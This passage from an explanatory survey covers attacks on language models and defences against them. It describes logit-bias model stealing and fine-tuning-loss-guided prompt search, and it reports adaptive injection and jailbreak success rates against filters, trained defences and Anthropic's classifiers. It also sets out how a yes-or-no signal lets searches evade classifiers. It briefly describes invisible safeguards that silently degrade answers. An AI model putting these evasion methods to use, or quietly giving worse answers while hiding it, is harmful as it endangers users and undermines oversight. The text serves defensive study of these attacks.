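z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Developers can add a bias to chosen logits to make those tokens more or less likely. A bias of 5 multiplies a token's odds by about 148, which raises a probability of 0.1% to about 13%. A user could therefore push a token onto the visible list and learn something about a probability that truncation would otherwise hide.

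In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this combination to recover the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. A user in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, dated OpenAI's change to 3 March, apparently in 2024. After the change, the bias still affected which tokens the model produced but not the reported probabilities.

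The companies made the change in response to model theft, but it also affected prompt searches. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, it made two earlier attacks on OpenAI's models ineffective. Their own search still worked because it needed only the short list of probabilities. The limit of 20 tokens was not a serious obstacle, because the word they wanted was often already on the list.

Hiding the probabilities while keeping logit bias would also have left models open to attack, because Carlini and colleagues could recover logits from a model's choice of tokens alone, although their best method then needed about 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) therefore calls removing the probabilities "theoretically insufficient". It argues that removing logit bias would work, but could make the service much less useful. According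 to *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026), the major models no longer accepted the specific queries used in the theft by 2026.

In April 2025, Google restricted its fine-tuning service in direct response to the attack that Labunets and colleagues had run through it. Google told them that it had ruled out training runs that barely change the model and that the service now handled several examples at a time. As a result, it said, attackers "can no longer correlate the reported loss values to the individual inputs".

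Suppose three candidate texts have losses of 2.0, 2.6 and 1.1, and the service reports only their average, 1.9. The third text is much better than the others, but the attacker can't tell which one lowered the average.

OpenAI introduced a similar restriction on its fine-tuning service around January 2025, before the researchers had prepared any report for the company. They don't know why OpenAI added it.

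### What the limits cost honest developers

Developers use logit bias to block unwanted words or keep a model's output in a fixed format. The forum user who noticed OpenAI's change had been using the bias to limit the list to a chosen set of tokens. This is useful, for example, for comparing a model's confidence in the possible answers to a multiple-choice question.

Carlini and colleagues suggested some milder restrictions. A company could replace the bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of its uses. It could also refuse requests that both use the bias and ask for probabilities, since their attack was about ten times cheaper with both. Limiting the number of biased queries would be harder, because an attacker can open several accounts, and tracking queries across all users raises privacy problems.

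Restrictions on fine-tuning affect more of what developers pay for, including control over the learning rate, which sets how strongly each step changes the model. The best learning rate depends on the size of the dataset, and a lower rate often makes training more stable. A minimum learning rate that blocks the attack can therefore block some legitimate training too.

Labunets and colleagues doubted that taking control away from developers would work as a general defence, mainly because of this drawback. They also considered shuffling the training data, keeping the loss calculation secret and screening uploaded data, but expected none of these to be a complete solution. Secrecy had already failed once, when they attacked Gemini without knowing exactly how Google calculated the loss. They gave arguments for their other doubts but did not test Google's new limits. Google ended fine-tuning in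 the Gemini API less than two months after introducing those limits, which left little time to test them.

### What the main services show now

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main developer interfaces, still lists both token probabilities and logit bias, with a warning that support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. OpenAI also offers logit bias on "supported" models, according to a help page. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, lists token probabilities and logit bias as unsupported in its documentation for the o-series, an earlier line of reasoning models.

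The restrictions can also depend on how a developer runs a model. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that GPT-5.2 accepts some settings that control randomness when its reasoning is off. This doesn't show whether the model then also returns probabilities.

On 14 January 2027, OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not reason before replying and are among the models that most clearly offered this signal. If their replacements mostly withhold probabilities, fewer models will be open to this kind of attack, even without a new security measure.

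When Andriushchenko and colleagues ran their tests in 2024, Anthropic returned no token probabilities for its Claude models. The Gemini API no longer supports fine-tuning on any model, so Google reports no fine-tuning loss through it.

### Noise in the returned probabilities

A service can also return approximate numbers. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, at settings that should have minimised randomness, and the probabilities for the first token varied. OpenAI still tells developers that it can't guarantee identical results for identical requests.

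This variation makes a search keep some bad changes and reject some good ones. Suppose two candidates differ by d in their true log-probability, and each reading has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. If the program reads each candidate once and keeps the one that looks better, then

chance of the wrong choice = Φ(−d / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If the true difference is a fifth of σ, the program chooses wrongly 44% of the time, which is little better than tossing a coin. If the difference equals σ, the error rate is 24%, and at three times σ it is only 1.7%. Noise therefore hides small improvements while leaving large ones visible.

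That fits the results on GPT-4 Turbo, where the handwritten prompt alone succeeded on 28% of requests, and adding the search, with starting points from earlier successes, raised this to 96%. Andriushchenko and colleagues say that the noise made the search less effective, but they had no noise-free version of the model for comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown. The loss that Google's fine-tuning service reported was also noisy, but it still helped the search.

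A company could add more noise deliberately. Carlini and colleagues expected that enough noise would prevent their model-stealing attack, at the risk of making the model less useful. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* proposes altering the logits with methods borrowed from watermarking, which hides a detectable pattern in a model's output. Both proposals concern theft, which requires precise values. A prompt search only requires finding out which of two candidates is better, so noise that stops theft may do much less to stop a search.

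Reasoning models may give an attacker an even noisier signal. The probability of the first word in the visible answer depends on the reasoning before it, which can differ each time, so the signal would be less stable even if the service returned exact probabilities.

### Transfer from an open model

An attacker who can't get a loss signal from a closed model can optimise an attack on an open model and then use it on the closed one. Hofer and colleagues tested this approach with prompt injections against agents. They tried strings that GCG had optimised on Qwen3-4B, unchanged, on seven other models. The test covered 20 pairs of user task and malicious task, with up to four strings per pair and six trials of each string. They included only strings that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, so that model's success rates are higher here than the 23% to 24% in their main test.

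| Model tested | A separate string for each pair | One string for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, where the search ran | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

Within the Qwen family, the attacks remained effective even on a model with almost 60 times as many weights. Strings optimised for many tasks kept about three-quarters of their success on Qwen3-32B, compared with two-fifths for strings optimised for a single pair. Optimising for many tasks at once probably leaves less opportunity to exploit details of one model. The larger and reasoning versions were somewhat more resistant, but with only 20 pairs, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

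The comparison lacks a plain-instruction control for the larger Qwen models. On Qwen3-4B, a plain instruction worked 20% to 25% of the time in the banking and Slack tasks, so some of the 22% to 36% success rate on the larger models may come from the instruction itself. The Gemini experiment gives another reason for caution, because texts found with random numbers sometimes transferred between versions almost as well as those found with the loss.

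Outside the Qwen family, the success rates were so low that a control would hardly matter. Hofer and colleagues conclude that GCG's strings are largely specific to a model family. They cite a large public attack competition in which there were also strong barriers to transfer between open models and the leading closed ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, for reasons they could not identify.

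Readable injections can also fail to carry over. Those that claimed special authority often worked on Qwen3-4B but mostly failed on GPT-5. The injections that worked on GPT-5 fitted in with the user's task.

A low transfer rate can still matter in prompt injection, since an attacker can send the same text to many people. If an injection reaches 10,000 assistants and works on 1% of them, it succeeds 100 times, though the real number would depend on what the assistants were doing when they read it. On GPT-5, one text that TAP had optimised for many tasks kept working on new combinations of office, banking and Slack tasks. It never worked on the travel tasks, which the search had not included.

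### Uneven results on Claude

In earlier tests, attacks transferred much better between companies' models. In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues combined their handwritten prompt with a string optimised on GPT-4 and sent the result to Claude models, allowing repeated tries.

| Claude version | Success of the attack carried over from GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 100% |
| 2.1 | 0% |
| 3 Haiku | 98% |
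| 3 Sonnet | 100% |
| 3 Opus | 0% |
| 3.5 Sonnet | 96% |

(Some of these rates are higher than those for the same models after 100 tries in the section on restarts, because the researchers arranged the prompt differently.)

Newer models weren't consistently more resistant to the attack. Claude 2.1 resisted it after it had broken 2.0 completely, but 3.5 Sonnet, the newest model in the table, was almost as vulnerable as 3 Sonnet. Testing only two models could have made the attack look universal (2.0 and 3 Sonnet) or useless (2.1 and 3 Opus).

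These results don't show how much the optimised string contributed, because it was used together with the handwritten prompt. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the prompt alone succeeded on every request. Some of the transferred attack's success on Claude may have come from the prompt's persuasive wording rather than from the string optimised with GPT-4's probabilities.

Researchers disagree about how general such attacks are, partly because they use "general" in different senses. Zou and colleagues called their 2023 attacks universal, because one string could work on many requests, and transferable, because it could also work on other models. The strings that Ben-Tov and colleagues tested support the first claim, but the second has less support. Published success rates for GCG collected by Andriushchenko and colleagues range from 86% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 4% on Claude 2.0. Zou and colleagues had suggested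 that such gaps arise partly because Vicuna, one of the models they optimised on, was trained on ChatGPT's replies and so resembled OpenAI's models more than others.

Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded from their tests that "no single approach worked sufficiently well across all target LLMs". The high success rates on some Claude versions and the low rates on GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 fit this conclusion. But the high rates come from jailbreaks that started from a strong prompt and a leading model, while the low rates come from Hofer and colleagues, who used injections from a small open model and required the agent to carry out an action. So we can't tell how much of the fall in success rates is due to better safety training.

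### Searching with only the replies

An attacker can also search for attacks directly on the closed model, using the text of its replies or only a yes or no as the signal, and researchers have succeeded with both. On GPT-5, text-guided search succeeded on nearly 5% of tries, compared with less than 1% for GCG strings carried over from open models in the main test by Hofer and colleagues.

The results that Andriushchenko and colleagues list for GPT-4 Turbo give a rough idea of what each kind of access was worth on one model:

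| Attack on GPT-4 Turbo | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt, no search | 28% |
| Search guided by the text of replies, two methods | 33% and 36% |
| Texts from one of those methods, found on another model | 59% |
| Handwritten prompt and search guided by probabilities | 96% |

The second and third rows come from another team, which used different requests and a different judge. Even so, the gap between 96% and the other figures is large enough to suggest that the probabilities helped a great deal. Surprisingly, transferred texts did better than a direct search with the same method, possibly because the other model refused less often and so gave the search clearer feedback.

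### How much hiding the signal buys

Hiding the probabilities helps most when ordinary attacks rarely work on a model and no similar open model exists. The attacker must then choose between strings found on other models, which seldom transfer, and a text-guided search, which has much rougher feedback. On GPT-5, both had low success rates per try, although repeated text-guided attempts still succeeded on 30% of the task pairs. It is unclear how much GPT-5's own resistance contributed to these low rates, because nobody outside OpenAI could run the same search with the probabilities visible.

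Hiding the signal does less to protect a weaker model. Access to the loss raised the success rate by about 21 percentage points on the two Gemini models, but the control without it still succeeded 44% and 61% of the time. The search could not be run on Claude 3 Opus because probabilities were not available, and the attack carried over from GPT-4 never succeeded. But Anthropic's service let users write the start of Claude's reply, and doing this succeeded 100% of the time without any search.

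Publishing a related model can also undo much of the benefit of withholding the signal. The Qwen results suggest that a company with a closed model and a smaller open one from the same family could be giving attackers a useful substitute for that signal. Hofer and colleagues tested only open Qwen models, so this remains to be shown for pairs such as Google's Gemini and Gemma. If a model's own weights are public, attackers can compute the signal themselves.

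Restricting a little-used feature therefore makes attacks slower and less reliable with little disruption to customers. Restricting fine-tuning is more disruptive, and whether it is justified depends on how many customers rely on the settings that an attacker would misuse. Either restriction also takes the signal away from outside researchers, so a model can look safer just because those researchers can no longer run their strongest tests. The company still has the hidden numbers and can run those tests itself.

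## Training, filters and system design against attackers who adapt

Even when a company hides the loss, an attacker can use the model's replies to guide a search. Defences therefore have to work against someone who learns from each failed attempt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, choosing and tuning an attack for each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, even though the original evaluations of most of them had found success rates near zero.

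An attacker's search needs a signal to follow, enough attempts, enough time, and a result worth the effort. Each type of defence is meant to remove one or more of these.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

| Type of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defences) | Adds instructions or markers to the model's input | Above 95% |
| Training (3) | Fine-tunes the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
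| Filtering (4) | Uses a separate model to block suspicious text | 71% to 94% |
| Secret checks (2) | Tests whether the model has been hijacked, in a way the attacker is not expected to know | Above 80% and 95% |

Nasr and colleagues attacked most of the defences with an automated search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new versions of an injection and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. The search was limited to 800 queries per case. They attacked other defences with reinforcement learning, which trains the attacking model on the scores it receives, and ran 32 sessions of five attempts per case. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

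Nasr and colleagues used GCG against only one defence, RPO, which adds an optimised passage to the prompt. GCG succeeded 96% of the time, close to the 98% for reinforcement learning. They still consider gradient attacks on text unreliable, because a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably, and they recommend attacks that work with the text directly. Stopping GCG is therefore only weak evidence that a defence is robust.

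People were still the strongest attackers. In 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This favours people because it compares a large group with a single run of the search. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

The results for the automated search on AgentDojo, the simulated office environment, also show what some defences cost in ordinary use:

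| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI filter | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard filter | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
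| PromptGuard filter | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor filter | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON (secret check) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

PIGuard and MELON stopped every fixed attack on Gemini, but the adaptive search got past them in most cases. PIGuard held up best on Gemini but nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the model completed.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. The Gemini results fit that conclusion, but Spotlighting was associated with a drop in attack success from 75% to 47% on GPT-5 Mini. Some of this drop may be due to chance, because they ran the search only once per case and found that results varied a lot between runs. Similar variation could explain why the Protect AI filter appears to have made GPT-5 Mini easier to attack, although that figure also leaves out some cases.

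### Whether the budgets were too generous

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. In their view, a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of processors does not offer the kind of security that cryptography does.

A developer could object that few real attackers would make that much effort, so a defence that stops everyone else is still valuable. Anthropic's filters, for example, are meant mainly to stop less skilled people with smaller budgets.

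The objection is weak for the defences in the table, because breaking them did not take many queries. Successful searches needed a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the defence and the model. The search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries.

The attacker's access to feedback is a better reason to doubt that the results apply in practice. The search used the agent's full output and, when it attacked a filter, the filter's confidence score, but an outsider would often see neither. Hiding the score would make the search harder, though the people in the competition had less feedback and still broke every defence they faced.

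Success per attempt was often low in the competition. Against one version of Gemini, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. But in the PromptGuard challenge, the rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was higher with the filter (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). Participants put more effort into some challenges than others, so these rates are a poor way to rank defences.

### Training against attacks

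Training can make the attacker's target output so unlikely that a search finds few changes that reduce the loss, which deprives the attacker of useful signal and time. After SecAlign training, GCG's loss stayed high throughout the search. But attackers can choose a different target or use another signal.

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, retested SecAlign and StruQ, which had cut GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 0% and 4%. Those results came mainly from tests with one injected instruction, which was to print a particular word. Jia and colleagues used injections that gave the model a different task, drawn from seven language tasks or a set of exam questions. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and a higher attack score means the model did the attacker's task better.

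| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, language tasks | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| GCG adapted to the defence, language tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| GCG, exam questions | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| GCG adapted to the defence, exam questions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Ordinary ability, language tasks | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Ordinary ability, exam questions | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

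Much of the apparent protection disappeared even without an adapted attack, because the injected tasks were more varied. SecAlign still helped on the language tasks. The GCG tests used only 50 language cases and 25 exam cases. Some successes on the exam may be luck, since a model that often answers wrongly will sometimes give the attacker's answer by chance.

Pandya and colleagues' attack uses the model's attention as its signal rather than the probability of the target. It succeeded in 57% of cases on a SecAlign version of Llama-3 and 75% on a SecAlign version of Mistral. The success rate rose when they allowed more added tokens, and with enough of them even ordinary GCG began to break both defences. The attacker needs access to the model's weights and must know everything else in its input, which Pandya and colleagues admit is often unrealistic.

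An attacker does not need this access. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger model trained in a similar way, Nasr and colleagues raised the success rate from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with a search that used only the agent's output. Attacks designed by AI agents also broke this model, but they used its loss. The larger model did not show the drop in ability that Jia and colleagues found. It completed 73% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 57% for the Llama model it came from.

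Defences that train a model on a collection of attacks fail for a similar reason. Developers hope that the model learns a general rule, but an attacker can search for inputs unlike any in the collection. According to Nasr and colleagues, experience with image models suggests that this training gives real robustness only when it keeps generating new attacks on the current version of the model. Even then, it protects only against the kinds of attack included in that search.

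Finding new attacks during training takes a lot of computation. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach that takes less, because it alters the model's internal representations instead of searching for real tokens. With eight attack steps per round, the attack still takes about two-thirds of the computation. In tests on models that classify text, the paper's improvements cut the total by 29.6% on average, with a moderate loss of robustness.

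### How Google hardened Gemini

Google used this kind of training on a commercial model. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) generated thousands of successful injections against Gemini, then trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore them and carry out the user's request. They tested it on attacks designed to make the model send a user's passport number to the attacker. Each attack had to produce a single text that would work on many users.

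| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (readable text) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic (readable text) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (random-looking tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success fell by 47 percentage points on average after the training, and Shi and colleagues saw no noticeable loss of general ability. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool, yet some of the protection carried over to the calendar. Beam Search almost stopped working, while TAP still succeeded nearly every time on the calendar, so the training was much better at stopping strange strings than persuasive text. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater general ability may have partly offset the effect of the training, because a model that follows instructions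 better can also follow an attacker's instructions better.

Shi and colleagues first tested both models on a fixed set of 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. The injections worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that without further tests they would have overestimated the new model's robustness.

However, adaptive attacks are not always stronger. Shi and colleagues also tested eight other defences with three attacks each. Attacks optimised against the defence did at least as well as those optimised without it in 16 of the 24 combinations, and worse in the other eight. The researchers suspect that some defences give the search a poor signal without making the model much safer, so a careful test should also include attacks found on the undefended model.

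TAP succeeded much less often in the calendar test when a warning after the untrusted text told the model not to reveal private information. With this warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5, so most of the reduction came from the warning and a little from the training. The warning may have done better than the prompting defences tested by Nasr and colleagues because it forbids the exact harm that the test measures. However, it could also stop a user from sharing information on purpose, and Shi and colleagues expect it to be less effective against more complex attacks.

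Nasr and colleagues later attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model in the same generation, and their search succeeded in every AgentDojo case, after a median of 13 queries. They optimised a new text for each case instead of one for many users, but a targeted attacker could do the same.

### Filters on unusual text and internal activity

A filter can be added without changing the model. An early type measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text surprising:

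perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(x_i) )

Here n is the number of tokens, and p(x_i) is the probability that the language model gives token i after the tokens before it. The perplexity is 4 if every token has a probability of 25%, and 10,000 if every token has a probability of 0.01%. GCG's strings often resemble the second case, so a filter can reject a large share of the texts that GCG would try.

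An attacker can respond to a perplexity filter by searching only for readable text. Shi and colleagues set such a filter to block 1% of harmless texts, and their best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also more names, code and foreign words in ordinary documents.

Trained filters can catch readable attacks, but they also miss some attacks and flag harmless texts. Jia and colleagues found that an earlier version of PromptGuard flagged 89% of the harmless texts in one test set. Nasr and colleagues tested a later version, which hardly affected ordinary tasks, but nearly as many fixed attacks got through as with no filter. Many of the texts that got past filters in their study contained nothing obviously harmful, so a filter that blocked them would probably also block many legitimate messages.

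Other detectors examine a model's internal activity instead of the text. JBShield checks that activity for signs of harmful content and of a jailbreak, and GCG's reported success rate against it was 0% in some settings. When Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, adapted GCG to this detector on Llama-3-8B, the attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average. They then built a replacement that checks for consistency across several layers. Their best attack on the replacement assumed full knowledge of how it worked, but succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. The same researchers designed both the replacement and the attack on it, so another team may find a stronger attack.

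### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has put far more work into filters of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters, one for users' messages and one for the model's replies. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples based on a written list of what is allowed and forbidden, which it calls a constitution. When a new threat appears, the company can change the list and generate new examples. Filtering replies also helps against strings like GCG's, since the harmful answer is usually still readable.

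In a public test with about 3,700 hours of attempts, one person found a universal jailbreak, which here means a method that works on most forbidden questions in an area such as biological weapons. The filters raised computing costs by 23.7% and, according to Anthropic, refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes newer filters that assess the question and the reply together, because the older ones could miss harm that was visible only when both were read. Anthropic paid people to look for universal jailbreaks and counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

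| System | Queries sent | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| A cheap filter first, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The rate halved, but the counts are small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have found about four vulnerabilities, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The third system's result makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

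Using two stages saves money because most conversations need only the cheap filter. In the third system, the strong filter costs about three times as much as the cheap one but checks only about 10% of conversations. The average cost per conversation is therefore about 1.3 units (1 for the cheap filter and 0.3 for the strong one), instead of 3 units if the strong filter checked every conversation. The cheap filter can also be allowed more false alarms, since it only passes the conversation on for another check.

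The final version further reduces the computation needed for the first stage by reusing calculations the model has already done while writing its reply. It takes about one-fortieth as much computation as the single combined filter, which used about 50% more than the original pair. That works out at roughly 1% of the computation needed to run the model, the same as Anthropic's own figure. The final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first generation. In 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that got answers to all eight questions as detailed as those from an unprotected model.

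A low average refusal rate can still be a serious problem for people whose work resembles what the filter is designed to detect. In August 2026, Anthropic changed its safeguards on Claude Fable 5 so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic made the change to reduce false alarms, and continued to block requests in areas such as virology and toxicology.

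### An automated search against the classifiers

A filter of this kind removes most of the signal, because an outsider learns only whether it blocked a message, but a search can still sometimes succeed. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attack that uses only this yes-or-no answer. The attack got past the biology classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the input classifier protecting GPT-5, and the results carried over to questions that the search had not used.

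| | Claude Sonnet 4.5's classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost | $330 | $210 |

The attack on Claude's classifiers took about as many queries as testers had sent to Anthropic's older system in the table above, and it cost very little. But these figures leave out months of research. The attack also worked only on the filters, so the researchers needed a separate jailbreak, found by people, to get past the model's own refusals. They withheld some details of the method to make misuse harder.

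A filter that fails to block an attack can still limit what the attacker gains, because the tricks needed to get past it often make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 that disguised the request and the answer. The model's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. According to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), a newer attack reduced the capabilities of three Claude models by less than 5% and got past the latest deployed classifier 92% to 100% of the time. The classifier test used 25 biology questions.

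These results are consistent with the 1,700 hours of testing in which people failed to find a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the paid programme had already found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The filters appear to stop most people, but not a skilled team that can automate its search.

Defences look stronger in tests on known attacks. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks "in over 99% of cases" a jailbreak technique that had led to US export controls. The classifier is useful protection against people who copy that technique, but this result doesn't show how well it would work against someone searching for a new one.

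A company could deny attackers even the yes-or-no signal of a refusal by quietly giving a worse answer instead. Anthropic tried invisible safeguards on Claude Fable 5 for a different purpose, to limit help with developing frontier AI models. Researchers objected, and the company apologised two days after the model's release, according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026). If such a safeguard affects honest users by mistake, they may rely on the worse answer and won't know to report the problem.

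### Limits on attempts

The search against Claude's classifiers depended on continuing after a very large number of blocked messages. Davies and colleagues used accounts that were exempt from bans, and say that repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned. Suppose a company closes an account after 100 flagged messages, and a tenth of the attacker's messages are flagged. A search of 660,000 queries would produce 66,000 flags and use up 660 accounts. An attacker might get that many, but doing so would take far more effort than paying $330 for the queries.

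A rate limit is a weaker measure because it slows a search without ending it. At 1,000 messages a day, the same search would take nearly two years on one account but less than a week on 100 accounts. Companies can look for patterns across accounts in response. A search involves sending many texts that differ only slightly, which can look suspicious as a group even if each looks like random noise. Davies and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring, but their experiment doesn't show how well it would work because nobody enforced a ban.

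Monitoring many conversations also makes an imperfect detector more useful. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation after it replies. On Claude Fable 5, the system flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 94% of the most serious cases.

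A 1% false alarm rate would be too high for blocking messages, because it would stop one in a hundred harmless conversations. It matters much less when a company reviews an account's whole history. If errors were independent, an honest user with 100 conversations would get one flag on average, and the chance of getting ten or more would be below one in ten million. Someone who misused the model in all 100 would get about 78 flags.

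Real errors are not independent. The system could flag a virologist every day for the same legitimate work, so a person should review an account before the company closes it. The model that holds the conversation also assesses it, so an attack that misleads the model might mislead its assessment too. Zhang and colleagues use the system alongside other safeguards, and report that since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

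Limiting attempts works best when another defence forces the attacker to make many. The searches that broke defences on AgentDojo typically needed fewer than 110 queries, a number that might not stand out from ordinary use.

Limits on attempts are even weaker against prompt injection, because the attacker can develop the text on their own account and then send the victim a single email. The attack reaches the victim's assistant only once, so the provider has no pattern to notice unless many people receive the same text.

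### Designs that limit the damage

A different approach is to assume that the model will sometimes be hijacked and limit what happens next, which takes away the payoff. This matters because finding an attack can be so cheap. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 to create a highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. An attacker's expected profit is roughly

profit = n · p · v − c

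where n is the number of people who receive the injection, p is the chance that it works, v is the value of each success, and c is the cost of finding it. Suppose an injection reaches 10,000 assistants, works on 1% of them and steals $500 each time. The attacker gains $50,000. Making the search 13 times as expensive would add only $120 to a $10 cost. Requiring the user to approve any payment above $10 would cut the gain to about $1,000, provided that users notice and reject the fraudulent ones.

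Some designs go further by separating trusted instructions from untrusted data. The system plans its steps from the user's request alone, before the model reads any outside material. Say a user asks an assistant to look up the time of Thursday's meeting and email it to Anna. The system plans two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the time to Anna. If the calendar entry contains a hidden instruction to forward private files, the plan has no step for doing so.

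CaMeL, a 2025 design that treats the model as an untrusted component, Tool Filter and IPIGuard all belong to this group. Nasr and colleagues did not test these designs because their attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios. In those scenarios, the protection comes from the order of the steps, so a better search does not help, whereas training and filters only make a successful attack text harder to find.

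This protection covers only tasks the system can plan in advance. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the steps have to come from the email, and the system can't tell a legitimate request from a malicious one by its source alone. Nasr and colleagues say such designs suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. They suggest testing the designs on tasks where the plan partly depends on outside data. Results on tasks with fixed plans are weak evidence of how safe the designs would be in those cases.

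A fixed plan also doesn't guarantee that the data is accurate. In the meeting example, an attacker who can edit the calendar could still make the assistant send Anna the wrong time. The search that Labunets and colleagues ran on Gemini was especially successful at producing misleading summaries, which the assistant can write without a forbidden tool. Designs of this kind therefore protect better against unwanted actions than against false information.

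Restricting tools is simpler and can be combined with any of the other defences. An assistant that summarises emails may not need permission to send them, and one that books meetings may not need access to files. Shi and colleagues recommend building such protections around a model trained to resist injections, because they don't expect training alone to be enough. In the tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an attacker who often succeeded through the graphical interface never succeeded in a restricted coding environment.

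None of these designs does much against a jailbreak that asks for dangerous information, because the attacker wants the answer itself and receives it directly.
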